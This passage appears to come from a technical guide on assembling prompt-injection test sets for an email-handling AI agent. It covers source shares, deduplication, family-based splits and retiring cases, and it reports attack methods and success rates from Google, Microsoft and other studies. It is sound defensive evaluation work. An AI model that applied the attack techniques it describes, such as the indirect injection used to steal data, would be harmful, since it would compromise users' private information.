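Every defender lost some usefulness. Fine-tuning produced the more robust defenders, but it also reduced usefulness more in every comparison. With RL-Hammer's attacks, the number of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed fell from 39 to 15. An agent that can no longer do most of its ordinary tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's tasks too, so part of its apparent robustness may come from being less capable.

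The researchers suggest that fine-tuning causes this loss because the model only copies recorded actions. It isn't corrected if it starts abandoning tasks whenever harmless text sounds like an order. Reinforcement learning does penalise abandoning a task, but the reward is also zero for obeying the attacker, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

Training on more varied attacks need not make a model more suspicious of harmless text. Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks kept more of their usefulness than the others in three of the four settings, and came within one task of the best in the fourth. This may be because varied attacks make it harder to succeed by recognising surface features, although the wider range of practice tasks could also explain it.

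Defences outside the model can also make an agent worse at its tasks. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any tool output it flags, held ChatInject's success rate to 0.24% on Qwen3-4B, but the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks during those attacks, about half as many as with no defence. Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences that constrain the agent's whole system and found that they lowered its success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

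The full PIPETTE method, with its reasoning check and word-level feedback, removed the loss on the two small models. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2%, both slightly more than before training. Qwen3.6-27B completed almost as many tasks as before training when there was no attack, but its success rate on users' tasks during the tree-search attack fell from 97.5% to 87.5%. With SecOPD that rate was 95%, but the attack succeeded six times as often as with PIPETTE.

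## Combining sources into one set of cases

Each source misses different attacks, so large red teams usually draw on several. If a team pools its cases carelessly, one source can dominate the collection, or the test set can fill up with near-copies of the training set. Experiments support two of the remedies, holding out whole datasets and running fresh attacks on the current model, but the shares, caps, records and retirement rules below are based mostly on experience.

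### Dividing 1,000 cases

Suppose a team has room for 1,000 attack cases to test an agent that reads a company's email, drafts replies, forwards messages and edits the calendar. No study has established the best way to divide the cases among sources, so the shares here are only an illustration.

| Source | Cases | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and public reports | 100 | Real failures, but few records are detailed enough to rebuild |
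| Mutations | 250 | Five variants each of 50 attacks from incidents and experts, to test whether a defence has learned more than the original wording |
| Fuzzing | 150 | Finds attacks fitted to this agent, but tends to produce many relatives of a few seeds |
| Prompted generation | 300 | About nine cases for each of PIAtlas's 34 techniques, including ones nobody has yet tried on this agent |
| Human experts | 200 | New goals and attacks that chain several weaknesses, at a high cost per case |

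A team with years of logged attacks would raise the first share. A team testing a leading model might move 100 cases from mutation to the experts, because ready-made mutations now rarely work on such models.

The argument for paying experts comes from practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, divides work between people and automation. Its open-source tool PyRIT rewrites seed prompts, runs automated attacks and scores the answers, which lets the team cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs. People decide which risks matter, judge answers in fields such as medicine, and design attacks on whole systems. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to find a product's internal functions, then used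 a handwritten indirect injection to produce a script that called those functions and stole private data. The team did not run a controlled comparison of people and automation, so its experience supports using both but gives little evidence about how much of each to use.

Google reached a similar division after starting with manual testing. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that Google DeepMind made its first successful injections against Gemini in its test environment by hand. The team then found that it could not scale up manual testing because models changed quickly and their outputs varied from run to run.

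### Recording where each case came from

The team has to record each case's history when the case arrives, because later decisions depend on it. Google Workspace's catalogue includes attacks from human red teams, automated red teams, a bug bounty programme and public disclosures. Gavish reports that staff assign each new vulnerability to an owner. Microsoft's team describes each attack in terms of the system, the person the team is imitating, the techniques and exact steps, the weakness and the resulting harm.

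For the email agent, the record should also include the case's parent, its author or generating model, the date, the target version and settings on which the case first worked, and whether anyone has used it for training. Parentage is the hardest of these to reconstruct later. For example, when a fuzzer crosses two templates, the new template has two parents, which merges their families into one.

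The record should include the licence too. The developers of GuardNet, a small filter for injections and jailbreaks, found during an audit that some of their datasets did not permit their intended use. According to Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, retraining without those datasets lowered the filter's F1 score by about 0.16, and extra training on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.)

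### Removing duplicates

Comparing words or characters finds near-copies but misses two differently worded emails that both claim the chief executive has approved a transfer. The team therefore also labels each case by technique, goal and insertion point, and looks for cases that match on all three.

Labels from a language model are accurate enough for this if they are not too fine-grained. When Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the attacks from AutoPI and competing methods, they ran it three times on each text and kept the labels that at least two runs gave. The average overlap between runs was 0.84 for PIAtlas's 132 sub-techniques, 0.90 for its 34 techniques and 0.96 for its six classes. Matching on sub-techniques would miss more duplicates because their labels disagreed. Real injections often combine several techniques, so the comparison should use each injection's whole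 set of labels.

Some filters stop one wording of an attack but miss another, so deleting every match would remove useful cases. The team might instead keep up to six cases per group, choosing those with the least similar text.

Cases can also share vocabulary without being copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that safety datasets overuse words with obvious negative associations, which prompt a model to refuse. When the researchers removed these words but kept the malicious intent, models that had seemed reasonably safe, including Gemini 3 Pro, became unsafe. Checking for alarming words that recur across the email cases could reveal the same problem.

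### Capping sources and setting quotas

GuardNet has the most explicit published rules for balancing sources. It took at most 8,000 examples from any one dataset, though one component of the final system used a cap of 50,000. It also set minimum quotas for persona jailbreaks, hijacked goals, data theft through structured output, and attacks in several languages.

They also adjusted how often training drew on each source by weighting each example in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples in its source. This gives the source as a whole a weight proportional to √*n*. A source of 8,000 examples therefore appears four times as often as a source of 500, rather than 16 times as often, as it would with plain random sampling.

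In the email collection, no source supplies more than 300 cases. The team might also limit any one person or fuzzing seed to 20 cases, since one contestant wrote all of the largest group of near-copies in the 2025 contest. To protect small categories, the team could set quotas of at least 50 cases from each PIAtlas class and at least 50 that arrive by calendar invitation, a route that a search through old emails would miss.

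Neves and colleagues varied the datasets but did not test the cap, quotas or weights separately. Adding sources raised F1 on one unseen dataset from 0.46 to 0.87 without changing the network, while stronger regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting, added only 0.048. But adding four more attack-rich datasets later coincided with a fall from 0.87 to 0.74 on the developers' own test. That test has only 50 prompts, which were written by a language model and probably overlap with public attacks. The evidence supports wider coverage in general, but gives no reason to prefer a cap of 8,000 to some other cap.

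GuardNet's final F1 was 0.92 on those 50 prompts, but the developers had chosen the alarm threshold to suit those prompts. On 200 unseen prompts from a public benchmark, its F1 was 0.71. Half of those 200 prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.67.

### Splitting by attack family

The team must now decide which cases to use for training a defence and which to use for testing it. In the email collection, each of the 50 mutated attacks has five variants, forming a family of six. If the team puts a random 80% of cases into the training set, nearly every test case from these families will have a close relative there, because the chance that all five relatives stay out of training is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

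Suppose a filter catches 98% of attacks from families it trained on and 60% of attacks from other families (both rates are invented). The random split gives a score of about 98%. If the team instead puts 40 whole families into training and the other ten into the test, the score is 60%.

Real filters show a smaller but still serious gap. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With a random split, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the random split overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5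 percentage points.

| Test dataset | Accuracy with the dataset partly in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav, mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron, ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard, mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron result matters most for an email agent. All the Enron emails are harmless, so any that the classifier flags are false alarms. The false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron emails. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the individual gaps are approximate.

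One likely reason is that 11 of the datasets, including Enron, contained only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can do well on these by recognising the dataset, and another classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting examples and balancing the two classes. None closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Sampling weights like GuardNet's may still be worth using, but they don't replace testing on datasets held out of training.

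Fomin held out datasets, which isn't quite the same as holding out families of attacks, because descendants of one jailbreak can appear in two datasets and a single dataset can contain hundreds of unrelated attacks. The email team can use its parentage records to keep families together. It can also run further tests that hold out an entire technique or every case from one source, much as OpenAI held out agentic coding when it trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

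When Shi and colleagues at Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, they included attacks that misused the email function but held out those that misused the calendar function. They also kept the conversations and secrets used in training separate from those used in testing. They then ran new attacks against the trained model.

| Adaptive attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
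|---|---|---|
| Tree search, with a model rewriting the text | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| One model proposing text and another criticising it | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Search over random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Training nearly halved the tree search's success rate on email, but this protection hardly carried over to the calendar tool, which the training had left out. Resistance to random tokens did carry over, so one held-out score cannot represent every kind of attack.

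Splitting by family can make the measured score less precise. The ten test families contain 60 cases, but if relatives succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than ten independent cases. A score of 60% would then have a standard error of about 15 points. The team can reduce this error by rotating which families it holds out and retraining each time. Fomin's classifiers took minutes to retrain, but repeated retraining of a large model would be expensive.

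### Adding harmless look-alikes

The team also needs harmless cases that resemble the 1,000 attacks, so that a defence can't pass by flagging every request. GuardNet included short commands, requests for structured output and innocent role-play, because a filter might flag these prompts for their form alone.

Useful look-alikes for the email agent include an urgent request from a manager, a genuine error notice and a newsletter about prompt injection. Some should involve sensitive data. Shi and colleagues point out that a user may legitimately want an assistant to send private information to someone they trust. If the user asks the agent to send their passport number to a travel agency and it refuses, it has failed the case.

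The more harmless look-alikes the team tests, the lower the false alarm rate it can demonstrate. If the agent handles 300 varied harmless emails without a false alarm, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate on similar emails is below 1%. With 50 emails, the same result would only rule out rates above about 6%.

GuardNet shows why these cases should come from more than one source. It wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts in its developers' test but 53% on the public benchmark, where it used the threshold that gave the best F1 score. Neves and colleagues did not separately measure the effect of adding look-alikes.

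### Retiring and refreshing cases

Cases that no current target fails take time to run and inflate the average pass rate. But one strong model passing a case is not enough reason to drop it, because other models may still fail it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. On a benchmark of injections from Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for the most capable version of GPT-5.6, according to the system card extract in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

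A few passes don't show that a case is obsolete either. An attack that works 1% of the time will fail 15 times in a row about 86% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the team can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The team could save this longer check for cases it is about to retire and run it on every model the agent might use. It could then archive the cases that pass and rerun them before each release, because a later model may regress.

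New cases should come from attacks on the current version. Before running the adaptive attacks in the table above, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections written against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The set used five tools absent from the training data, so it would have looked like a careful held-out test. The researchers write that, without the adaptive attacks, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

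Older attacks are still worth including alongside adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tested three attack methods against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded at least as often as attacks written against the undefended model. In the other eight, the unadapted attacks succeeded more often, possibly because the defence gave the adaptive search misleading feedback.

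Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, combine fixed and adaptive tests. Anthropic warns in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic's card from May 2026 covers an external benchmark, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the model for rewards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also added a new injection benchmark.

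Microsoft's team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. After each round, the email team can add the new successful attacks and retire cases that have stopped working, but this will change the collection's average score even if the agent stays the same. To compare versions of the agent, the team needs to run them all on the same dated edition of the collection, with the same number of attempts per case.
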